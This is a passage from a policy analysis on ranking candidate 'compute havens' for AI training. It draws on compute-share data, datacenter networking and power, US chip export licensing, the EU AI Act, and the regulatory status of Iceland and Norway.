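Epoch AI bases its newest country shares of AI compute on customs records, which can show where advanced AI chips go because companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports a higher US share, 78%, for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slow.

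The older cluster list gave similar results. In May 2025 it showed about three-quarters of performance in the United States and 15% in China, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. Epoch AI built that list from news reports, research papers and company statements, so its rough agreement with the customs data is good evidence that the US share is right. But Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the list covered only 10 to 20% of world performance in March 2025, and Epoch AI has since stopped supporting it. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the Chinese entries only as lower bounds.

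The datacenter database that replaced it covers an estimated 46% of world AI compute as of December 3, 2026, but the true figure could be from 30 to 79%. It is also a poor source for country shares, because Epoch AI started with the United States. The first version, in November 2025, held 13 sites, all American, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI has since added foreign sites and accepts smaller ones abroad than in the United States.

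A small country could still hide a useful amount of compute from all these sources. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and says it can miss obscure sites and those under 100 MW. Many countries don't publish building permits online. Some datacenters also lack visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. A single 100 MW site is also too small a part of the world total to show up in national shares.

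Customs data have the opposite weakness, because chips may not stay in the country that imports them. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. An analyst relying on Malaysian records would have counted many of those servers as still in Malaysia. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough to fill five or six 100 MW sites.

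For a small candidate, a zero in Epoch AI's data means only that nobody has reported a site. Before accepting it, the analyst should check server imports, look for new construction near large substations, and search the online marketplaces where small companies rent out GPUs. Even confirming a site doesn't show who is using it, since customers can log in from anywhere, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out.

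### Why a Bitcoin mine is not an AI datacenter

Cheap hydropower attracted Bitcoin miners to several of the candidates well before AI developers took an interest. Mining machines can only repeat one calculation, a cryptographic hash. A 100 MW mine therefore has no AI capacity, and converting it would require replacing every machine.

The building is usually unsuitable too. Many mines are sheds or shipping containers with large fans that blow outside air over the machines. AI chips are packed much more tightly. At the Abilene site's 2 kW per chip, a standard Nvidia rack of 72 chips, about the size of a wardrobe, accounts for more than 140 kW. Racks like this need liquid piped to the chips to cool them.

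Mines also differ greatly from AI datacenters in their networking. Mining machines work independently and send out very little data, so a mine can run on a basic internet connection and cheap cables. During training, thousands of AI chips exchange results many times a minute, and slow links leave them idle. Epoch AI notes that even some GPU clusters lack the networking for the most demanding AI work.

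Mines also tend to have little backup power. When the electricity stops, a miner loses some income but no work, so miners often accept cheap interruptible contracts. A company with paying AI customers would need to add generators and batteries, although a training run can tolerate interruptions.

A Bitcoin mine's substation and grid connection save a developer more time than money. Epoch AI estimates capital costs of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. On those figures, a 100 MW conversion would still need $2.6 billion of computing equipment, and the old site would save only part of the other $1.2 billion. Applied Digital, which had hosted Bitcoin miners at Ellendale, North Dakota, planned separate new buildings of 100 and 150 MW there for AI.

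The analyst should record cryptocurrency mines under power, as sites where a datacenter could get electricity sooner, and leave them out of the operating AI capacity. A mine's grid connection is only useful if the mining company can transfer its electricity contract to a new use. Some utilities sell to miners under special tariffs, and a government may object if the new customer wants firm power at the same price.

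### Cables, landing points and overland routes

Data leaves a country through fibre-optic cables. Subsea cables carry nearly all traffic between continents, and a modern one can carry hundreds of terabits a second. Each comes ashore at a landing point, where a station connects it to the land network. A landlocked country buys terrestrial transit, meaning its traffic crosses one or more neighbouring countries by land before it reaches a landing point or a large internet exchange.

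Anchors and fishing gear cause most damage to subsea cables, and a repair can take days or weeks. On land, construction crews usually cause the damage. A country with several routes can redirect its traffic if the routes are physically separate. Two cables that share a landing station or a trench can fail together, so counting cables on a map may overstate how secure the connection is.

The best free source on subsea cables is the research firm TeleGeography's map, which shows landing points and opening dates. The ITU maps overland fibre, though less completely. PeeringDB, a public directory, lists the exchanges where networks meet, and the RIPE Atlas project measures network delays using small devices that volunteers host around the world. None of these sources shows how much capacity a new customer could rent or at what price. Quotes from two or three carriers are a better source for both.

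### What training and inference need from a link

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every 1,000 km of cable between a datacenter and its users adds 10 milliseconds to a round trip. At 10,000 km, each exchange would take at least a tenth of a second longer. Industry interviewees for the Oxford census said this delay can spoil voice assistants, and saw it as one reason inference chips are spread more evenly around the world than training chips. Users would hardly notice it when waiting half a minute for a long written answer.

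Text also needs little network capacity, far less than images or video. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and take up about four bytes each. A million people each receiving 100 tokens a second would need about 3.2 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) in total, before technical overhead. For text services, a reliable connection therefore matters more than a very large one.

Training data mostly needs to be delivered only once. A 10 Gbit/s link can transfer 60 terabytes of text, or around 15 trillion tokens, in about 13 hours, and that is enough text to train a large language model. The finished model is smaller. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The table's figures are for a developer that has the whole link to itself.

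| What has to cross the link | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Training text, 60 terabytes | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Video collection, 10,000 terabytes | 2.5 years | 3 months | 9 days |

A 13-hour transfer is trivial next to a month-long training run, and even 5.6 days is tolerable. A developer could also skip the network and fly the text in on three 20-terabyte hard drives. A slow link would be a real obstacle only for a very large video collection. If the connection fails during a run, the chips can keep working because they exchange data with each other inside the building.

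Cloud customers already behave as if distance matters little for training. The Oxford interviewees said that developers in other countries could usually send training jobs to US regions with little loss of performance. Newer training methods also need less traffic between sites.

### Whether to exclude landlocked countries

A ranking could require every candidate to have at least one subsea cable landing. Paraguay, Ethiopia, Bhutan, Laos and all five Central Asian states would fail because they are landlocked. Among the candidates with cheap hydropower, only Iceland and Norway would pass, and European rules apply in both. The requirement would therefore exclude every candidate that might combine cheap hydropower with weak AI rules.

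Landlocked countries usually pay more for international capacity, and a neighbour can raise the price or cut the connection in a dispute. These risks matter to a commercial operator, since giving wary customers a 5% discount would cost it more than five times what it would save by paying Paraguay's electricity price instead of the US one.

A coast is only a rough proxy for a good connection. Landlocked Switzerland had a cloud region with GPUs in the Oxford census because it can reach the rest of Europe by many overland routes. A coastal country with one ageing cable could have a worse connection. The number of separate routes, the capacity for rent and the measured delay to users describe the connection directly for both landlocked and coastal candidates.

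The cable test is wrong for training because it would exclude a country over a link that the developer needs for only a few hours at the start and a few minutes at the end. Connectivity should count in full when ranking countries for inference for paying customers, and two physically separate routes should be required. For training, a working link of 1 Gbit/s should be enough to pass, and extra capacity should earn no further points. Every candidate in this ranking should be able to meet that standard, so connectivity will do little to separate them as training sites.

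## Scoring regulation and the reach of foreign law

The candidates differ little in connectivity as training sites, so their ranking depends more on regulation. Regulation is also harder to score, because two AI laws can impose very different duties, and a country with no AI law may still host chips subject to conditions set by the United States. The analyst therefore needs one score for the host country's own rules and another for foreign reach, meaning the power of other countries' laws over the site.

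### Three parts of the local score

A country's AI rules can be weak because no law covers training, because no authority can enforce the law, or because the government won't help other states. A single mark for strictness would hide which of these problems a foreign regulator faces, so the table marks law, enforcement and cooperation separately, with higher marks for stronger rules.

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
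|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of training | No AI law, or a law only on uses such as hiring | The law mentions development, or affects it only through rules for public services | Developers of large models have duties that depend on training compute |
| Inspection and punishment | No authority has a mandate | An authority can ask questions or publish criticism, or has stronger powers it cannot use in practice | An authority can demand records, and can fine developers or stop their work |
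| Cooperation with other states | No sign of cooperation | The government has signed declarations or answers some requests | The government regularly shares information and acts on requests |

South Korea gets 2 for coverage. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-performance AI" defined partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. China gets 1. Its rules on generative AI cover training data and security assessments, but they apply to public-facing services, so a company that trained a model and kept it for itself would probably fall outside them. A law's title doesn't determine this score, so for Kazakhstan, which has an AI law, the analyst has to read what the text requires of someone training a model.

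A country can also have a statute but little power to enforce it. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance. It sets no fines or criminal penalties for private firms, so Japan scores 1 for inspection and punishment. Malaysia asked Washington for the names of chip importers, which showed that it was willing to cooperate but poorly equipped to enforce its own rules.

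The United Kingdom has an even wider gap between its marks. It gets 0 for coverage of training because it has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office. Yet it is leading a diplomatic effort to agree on common rules. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

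The compact would probably change few scores in this ranking at first. Saudi Arabia is the only candidate with its own seat in the G20, and governments usually decide for themselves how to apply international principles. The compact would have more effect if chip exporters made its terms on disclosure and independent checks a condition of sale.

### The August 2026 evaluation framework

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a much more detailed method for comparing what national AI policies contain, with eight jurisdictions in mind: China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Their policy information is current to August 15, 2026.

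The evaluator first lists every official document that counts, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance, and sets a cutoff date so that no one can add a favourable document after seeing a poor result. The evaluator then checks the documents against 25 criteria, each divided into sub-criteria, and cites the provision behind every score.

| Category (20% of the total each) | Criteria | Weight of each criterion |
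|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | Safety standards; red teaming and auditing; human oversight; limits on system access; long-term governance and resilience | 4% |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | Institutional capacity; clarity; enforceability; measurability; resources; incentives | 3.3% |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | AI lifecycle; range of risks; stakeholder inclusion; adaptability; international harmonisation | 4% |
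| User rights and protection | Fairness; transparency; privacy; accountability | 5% |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | Societal benefit; innovation; economic growth; social equity; public trust | 4% |

Each sub-criterion gets a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means a defined search found no provision, and a 2 means the government acknowledges the issue but commits to nothing specific. A concrete but incomplete provision gets a 3, and a clear one gets a 4. A 5 requires details such as who is responsible, what procedure they follow and, where relevant, how the rule is enforced. The overall score is an average of averages, with sub-criteria weighted equally within each criterion and criteria weighted equally within each category.

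If the evaluator can't establish whether a provision exists, the item is "not scorable" and drops out of the average. The final report states what share of the items received a score. This rule would be useful for Laos or Turkmenistan, where failing to find a provision through an English search is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Prabhakar and colleagues published no totals or ranking from the framework, leaving full scoring to a later study with several independent evaluators. Their one worked example compares the legal force of three documents. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 because they are binding legislation, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would get 2 because it is detailed but voluntary. They caution that these scores do not measure quality, since voluntary guidance can describe a practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute.

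The default total would be a poor way to find compute havens because the six criteria closest to the three parts of the local score carry only about 23% of the weight. These criteria are safety standards, auditing, institutional capacity, enforceability, lifecycle coverage and international harmonisation. A country that scored 1 on all six and 5 on everything else would still average 4.1. Generous research grants and strong privacy law could therefore help give a high total to a country where nobody supervises training. A study of havens should use different weights, which the framework permits if the evaluator declares them in advance and also reports the default result.

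Prabhakar and colleagues also score only written rules, so a well-drafted law could score well even if nobody enforced it. The analyst needs separate evidence of enforcement, such as fines, inspections or a regulator's staff and budget. Broader indices cover more of the candidates but measure different things. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, for instance, covers 195 governments and assesses whether they can use AI for public benefit. A country could score low on it whether it has a large unsupervised datacenter or no datacenters at all.

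### Chips: US export licensing

At most sites, foreign law applies most strongly through chips. US export controls cover advanced AI chips worldwide, even after a sale. The current regime comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinds the 2025 "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced. The new rule's text refers to "SI semiconductors" because US government documents now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

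BIS groups countries by the concerns it has about them. Group D:1 covers national security, D:4 covers missile technology and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The table lists the main licence requirements, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains in more detail.

| Destination or user | Is a licence needed? |
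|---|---|
| Countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Yes |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Yes, except for companies with a US headquarters or parent, subject to reporting |
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operates | Yes |
| A datacenter in any country that supplies such companies with significant computing power | Yes, except for commercial recommender systems |
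| Other destinations and users | Generally no |

The headquarters rule prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the license requirement by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement, which dates from November 2023, remained in force after the diffusion rule collapsed (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

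The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists all five Central Asian states, Laos, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in Country Group D, but not Norway or Paraguay. The 2021 edition lists Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Laos under D:1. The United Arab Emirates was in Group D in 2024 but is missing from the August 2026 copy, so the analyst should confirm its status with the bureau. Large Gulf projects may also have to meet conditions that Washington negotiates separately.

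The rule on datacenters is new. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies barred from buying chips could therefore still rent them in places such as Malaysia.

BIS defines significant computing power as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. A site as efficient as Colossus 2 could provide that much computing power with less than 1 MW. At a third of their theoretical speed, the 750 H100s would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers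 rentals too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

The restrictions still apply after the chips are sold. If a datacenter bought its chips for local customers and later began supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, it would need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. Datacenters that share workloads over a network count as one site. Operators also have to check who owns their customers. Operators already serving restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence.

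BIS attaches further conditions to chips it licenses for China. A Federal Register notice caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Governments have a reason to cooperate too. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A small country that had just built a datacenter could lose its supply of replacement chips. That threat might lead it to cooperate more with Washington even if it never passed an AI law.

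US export controls mainly determine who can use the chips. They require no safety tests and do not limit the size of the model an approved customer can train. A British or Paraguayan company could buy chips for a site in Paraguay without a licence, provided it had no restricted owner, customer or end use. The controls therefore leave a large gap for a regulator worried about unsafe training rather than about China.

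### Operators: the study of 775 datacenters

A government can also give orders to its own companies when they run datacenters abroad. Under international law, a state has jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, as well as over its territory. If Microsoft operates a site in Norway, both Norway and the United States can claim authority over it.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues estimated how often this happens. In 2024 they searched for datacenter projects in 193 countries, using the AI search tool Perplexity followed by manual checks, and found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects, which included planned sites, supercomputers and cloud services, were worth $360 billion in total. The researchers counted a company as the operator if it ran the datacenter or provided the cloud service there, but not if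 it only supplied money or hardware. They used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity because few projects disclosed their chips.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
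| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies run relatively few of the projects but many of the most expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remainder, US jurisdiction could extend to about 76% of the total:

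0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The figure for AI datacenters is 80%. Both figures are rough, mainly because some operators are unidentified. If all of those operators were American, US companies would run 84% of the projects abroad by value. Public information on Chinese projects is also poor, which could make the US share look too high. The search prompt asked about "sovereign compute projects", so the sample may contain too many state-backed sites. The data ends in 2024, before the latest wave of AI construction.

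Jurisdiction does not guarantee control, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. A company may resist a foreign order in court, or the host government may forbid it to comply. The operator may also lack the information a regulator wants. The study's list of US operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. An operator like this knows how much electricity a customer uses but may not know what the customer is training. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out the chips as well, can see much more.

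The US rules that American operators must follow abroad are also limited. The US government can use these companies to enforce export controls or demand data, but the country has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and so no general law on training for them to apply. If Congress passed one, the government could quickly extend it to other countries through these operators, though not where local firms run the datacenters.

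For each site in the ranking, the analyst should record where the operator is headquartered, who ultimately owns it, and whether it rents out chips or only space. A national average is a poor substitute because operators in the same country can be based in different countries. For example, the study found both US and Chinese operators in Norway and Saudi Arabia, two of only five countries where it found both.

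### Markets: the EU AI Act

The European Union can regulate a model trained anywhere if the developer offers it in the EU. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Giving a model away can also count as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The Act also applies to companies outside Europe if their AI systems' output is used in the EU.

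The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and follow copyright rules, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold.

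The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of South Korea's. The 100 MW site that needs about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would pass it in three days. Even the 5 MW hall in the earlier example, with about 4,200 H100-equivalents, would pass it in less than three months. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run that produces the base model, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the EU total also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving part of the work into a later stage.

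However, better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. The same article cites research that found algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could now use a little over 10²⁴ FLOP to match the performance of a 10²⁵ FLOP model from August 2024, when the Act entered into force. The article recommends treating the threshold as a trigger for closer examination and updating it over time.

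A developer with European customers has good reason to comply, because the Commission can restrict its model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A group outside Europe that trained a model for its own use, and kept both it and its output out of the EU, would probably have no duties under the Act.

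### Does foreign reach leave any true haven?

There is a strong argument that foreign law leaves a host country's own rules almost no influence. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify, and American companies run much of the most valuable capacity. A developer that wants to recover the cost of a large model will usually want to sell it in Europe. A country with no AI law could therefore host a site where the United States controls the chips and the operator while the EU regulates the finished model.

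Large companies would find it hard to avoid all of these foreign laws. Smaller or more secretive developers might find it easier, because each law applies only under certain conditions. Suppose a local company owns the 5 MW hall, in a country that has no AI law and is outside Group D. The table shows what would happen if different customers rented the whole hall.

| Customer | US chip licence | EU AI Act |
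|---|---|---|
| Company with a Chinese parent | Needed, because the hall has more than five times the threshold | Applies if the company offers the model in Europe |
| British developer with European customers | Not needed | Applies, with extra duties once training passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Private group in a country outside Group D that keeps the model to itself | Not needed | Probably does not apply |

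The private group could train its model without oversight from either the host country or these two foreign regimes. US sanctions and bans on weapons work could still apply, but someone would first have to discover what the group was doing. The host country is therefore a haven for this kind of customer, even though every chip in the hall is American.

Even where foreign law clearly applies, enforcing it is a problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which exceeds the IT power of Colossus 2. US lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips involving the company Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If chips can be diverted from countries that receive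 this much attention, a licence for Turkmenistan or Laos offers limited assurance without inspections.

US policy also changes quickly. BIS issued the diffusion rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on some chips for China by replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse licences with case-by-case review. In November, BIS issued a rule tightening controls on remote access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, so the policy depends heavily on the current administration's priorities. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of its legal claims about existing datacenters open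 to challenge.

The Commerce Department can also bring more candidates under control by adding countries to the list of five, after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. Brazil is already on that list, so a surge of chip imports into neighbouring Paraguay would be an obvious reason to add Paraguay too.

Chips made in China could eventually offer a way around US licensing. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, cited reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the usable share of the Huawei AI processors it makes from 20% to 40%. But Rhodium also described the argument that demand within China would leave few chips for export. The study of 775 datacenters supports that view, since Chinese companies had a role in only 0.3% of AI projects by value. However, its data is two years old, and Chinese suppliers could gain a larger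 role. For now, weak enforcement and gaps in the law are better reasons to doubt the reach of foreign law than the supply of Chinese chips.

Each site should have separate scores for chips, operator and market: 0 if foreign law does not apply, 1 if it applies but cannot be enforced in practice, and 2 if it can be enforced. The analyst should assign these scores for a named type of customer, since the same datacenter can be closely controlled for one type and almost uncontrolled for another. Local law should be scored separately. If a site's only 2 comes from US chip licensing, a single US government decision could turn its host country into a haven.

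## Iceland and Norway: cheap power under European rules

Iceland and Norway both have cheap hydropower, but less of it to spare than you would expect from the prices. Lists of havens usually leave them out because they belong to the European single market. In late 2026, however, the EU AI Act had not taken effect in either country, which makes that reason weaker than it looks.

### Low prices and limited spare power

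The IEA's 2024 average power price for Norwegian heavy industry is $47 per MWh, $16 below the American figure. That saving makes up for less than two months of delay. Most Icelandic contracts with large users are confidential, but Landsvirkjun, the state power company, reports an average price for these customers, which has been around $40 per MWh in recent years.

Power is usually cheaper in northern Norway than in the rest of the country. ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker* attributes this to plentiful hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission. Norway has five wholesale price areas, and when the power lines out of the north are full, hydropower producers there have to sell to the few buyers nearby. A datacenter near the dams benefits from the lower price, but each large new one uses up some of the surplus that keeps the price low.

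Norway exported about 18 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2024, enough on paper to supply twenty 100 MW sites. Nscale, a British firm that rents out AI chips, could use most of that surplus. It plans a campus near Narvik that could grow to 520 MW, and it wants to build another of up to 1 GW in Hemnes, farther south. Running around the clock at full capacity, the two would use about 13 TWh a year. Norway's record demand is about 25 GW (Viseth, 2026, *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*), so Hemnes alone could add 4% to peak demand.

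The grid connection is a more immediate obstacle. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that the queue is so full that Hemnes can go ahead only if other projects drop out. Some probably will drop out, but an analyst should not assume that a new 100 MW site in Norway would get power quickly.

Iceland has no power cable to any other country, so it cannot import electricity in a dry year. It generates roughly 20 TWh a year, and about four-fifths goes to heavy industry, mainly aluminium smelters. One 100 MW datacenter would use more than 4% of that 20 TWh. When reservoirs ran low in the winter of 2021–22, Landsvirkjun cut deliveries to smelters and datacenters and turned away new cryptocurrency miners. Iceland easily meets the price criterion, but it may not have 100 MW of firm power to spare unless someone builds a new power plant or a smelter closes.

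Finland, which came third in the Carnegie model, and Sweden have similar power, but the AI Act applies directly in both because they are EU members.

### Stargate Norway

The largest AI project in either country, a campus at Kvandal, outside Narvik, began as an OpenAI project. OpenAI announced it in July 2025 with Nscale and the Norwegian investment group Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes 230 MW of capacity, an ambition to add another 290 MW, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker were to own the site equally, with OpenAI as one of the first customers.

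Norway's digital minister laid the foundation stone that November. Eidum (2025), in *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*, named OpenAI and Microsoft as the two main customers. OpenAI never signed, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more Nvidia Vera Rubin chips at the site, beyond an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. The new rentals begin in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, which also names Nscale as the owner. Aker holds a large stake in Nscale. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that a joint venture between Nscale and the regional energy company Nordkraft will manage the facilities.

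By September 2026, the contractor Hent had agreements for three buildings with a combined 100 MW, less than half of the first phase. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported that work had started and should finish in 2027, and still listed OpenAI as a customer. Bloomberg's report covers the contract itself and is more specific, so the analyst should record Microsoft as the user.

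Narvik's entry for late 2026 is therefore zero operating capacity, 100 MW under construction and the remaining 420 MW announced. If the first chips start running in 2027, the project will have taken 18 to 29 months from its announcement, close to Carnegie's estimate of 24 months for the United States. If the 100 MW refers to the whole facility, the three buildings could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

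### Chips already running, and the cables

Norway has other large datacenters. Viseth gives 150 MW for TikTok's site in Hamar and 240 MW for the first phase of Google's in Skien, which is under construction. These figures don't show how many chips suitable for AI training the sites have or will have, and both companies build mainly for their own services. Nscale has a smaller AI site at Glomfjord, of about 30 MW, and the public supercomputer Olivia has only 304 Nvidia GPUs.

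Iceland may matter more to someone who wants to rent chips this month. Crusoe, an American cloud company that the Oxford census did not cover, rents out Nvidia GPUs from an Icelandic datacenter. The country's operating AI capacity is probably in the tens of megawatts, though the total is unclear because several Icelandic datacenters have long mined Bitcoin. The government also seems to lack a full inventory, since its AI action plan for 2025–2027 includes a project to map the country's AI infrastructure and future needs.

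Both countries easily pass the connectivity test for training, and they also pass the stricter one for inference. Subsea cables link Iceland to Denmark, Ireland, Scotland (via the Faroe Islands) and Greenland. The cable to Ireland, which opened in 2023, is about 1,700 km long and adds around 17 milliseconds to a round trip. Norway has overland routes through Sweden and subsea cables to Denmark, Britain and the United States.

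### How an EU law reaches Iceland and Norway

The European Economic Area (EEA) extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The three countries adopt most single-market law but have no vote on it. New EU laws do not apply there automatically, not even regulations, which take effect directly in every member state.

Papers on financial law at Samráðsgátt, the Icelandic government's consultation portal, describe how an EU law comes to apply in the three countries. Their officials first decide whether the law falls under the EEA Agreement and whether it needs adapting. An adaptation might give a body of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), to which all three countries belong, a role that an EU institution has inside the Union. The EEA Joint Committee, made up of the EU and the three countries, then decides whether to add the law to the agreement. If it does, each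 country must bring the law into national law, usually through a statute if it is a major act.

This procedure is often slow. In April 2026, 595 acts were in force in the EU but missing from the agreement, only 20 fewer than the previous October, according to Norway's parliament (Stortinget, 2026).

The AI Act also poses a difficulty because it gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, and a non-member state can't simply accept orders from the Commission. A Norwegian ministry note of December 2024, published in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, concludes that this power needs an adaptation and that the Norwegian parliament has to approve the Act's incorporation. Apart from such adaptations, Norway cannot change the text.

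### Where the AI Act stands

Norway published a draft AI law in June 2025 and planned to have it in force by late summer 2026, but missed that date. The government now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, but the digital minister at the time, Karianne Tung, said progress depended on negotiations with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS hengerennå langt etter* (2026). In *The EU AI Act*, the Norwegian law firm BAHR considers it unlikely that the law will take effect before mid-2027. On October 30, 2026, the government opened another consultation, on the EU's recent amendments to its AI Act. Teige (2026) points out in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that this consultation changes no existing Norwegian rules.

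Iceland is no further ahead. In 2025, the Icelandic computing society Ský expected the Joint Committee to add the Act to the agreement by mid-2026 at the latest, according to its slides *Gervigreind tæknibylting deus ex machina*. Þorláksson's *Boðar fyrstu lögin og reglurnar gagnvart gervigreind* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister responsible for innovation was still promising the country's first AI legislation for the coming winter. EU membership would have offered another route, but 52.8% of voters rejected new accession talks in an August referendum, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026). The newspaper expects Iceland's place in the EEA to remain unchanged.

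The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* names the Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, as the coordinating authority for AI supervision. Parliament has not passed the law that Nkom would enforce. Even after it does, the main responsibility for large models would fall to the European Commission or, if the EEA adaptation follows the usual pattern, to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway follow EEA rules. Iceland has no AI law.

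EU amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, also postponed some of the Act's duties. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices now start in August 2028. These delays hardly affect a ranking of training sites, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied in the EU since August 2025.

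### A model trained in Norway and never offered in Europe

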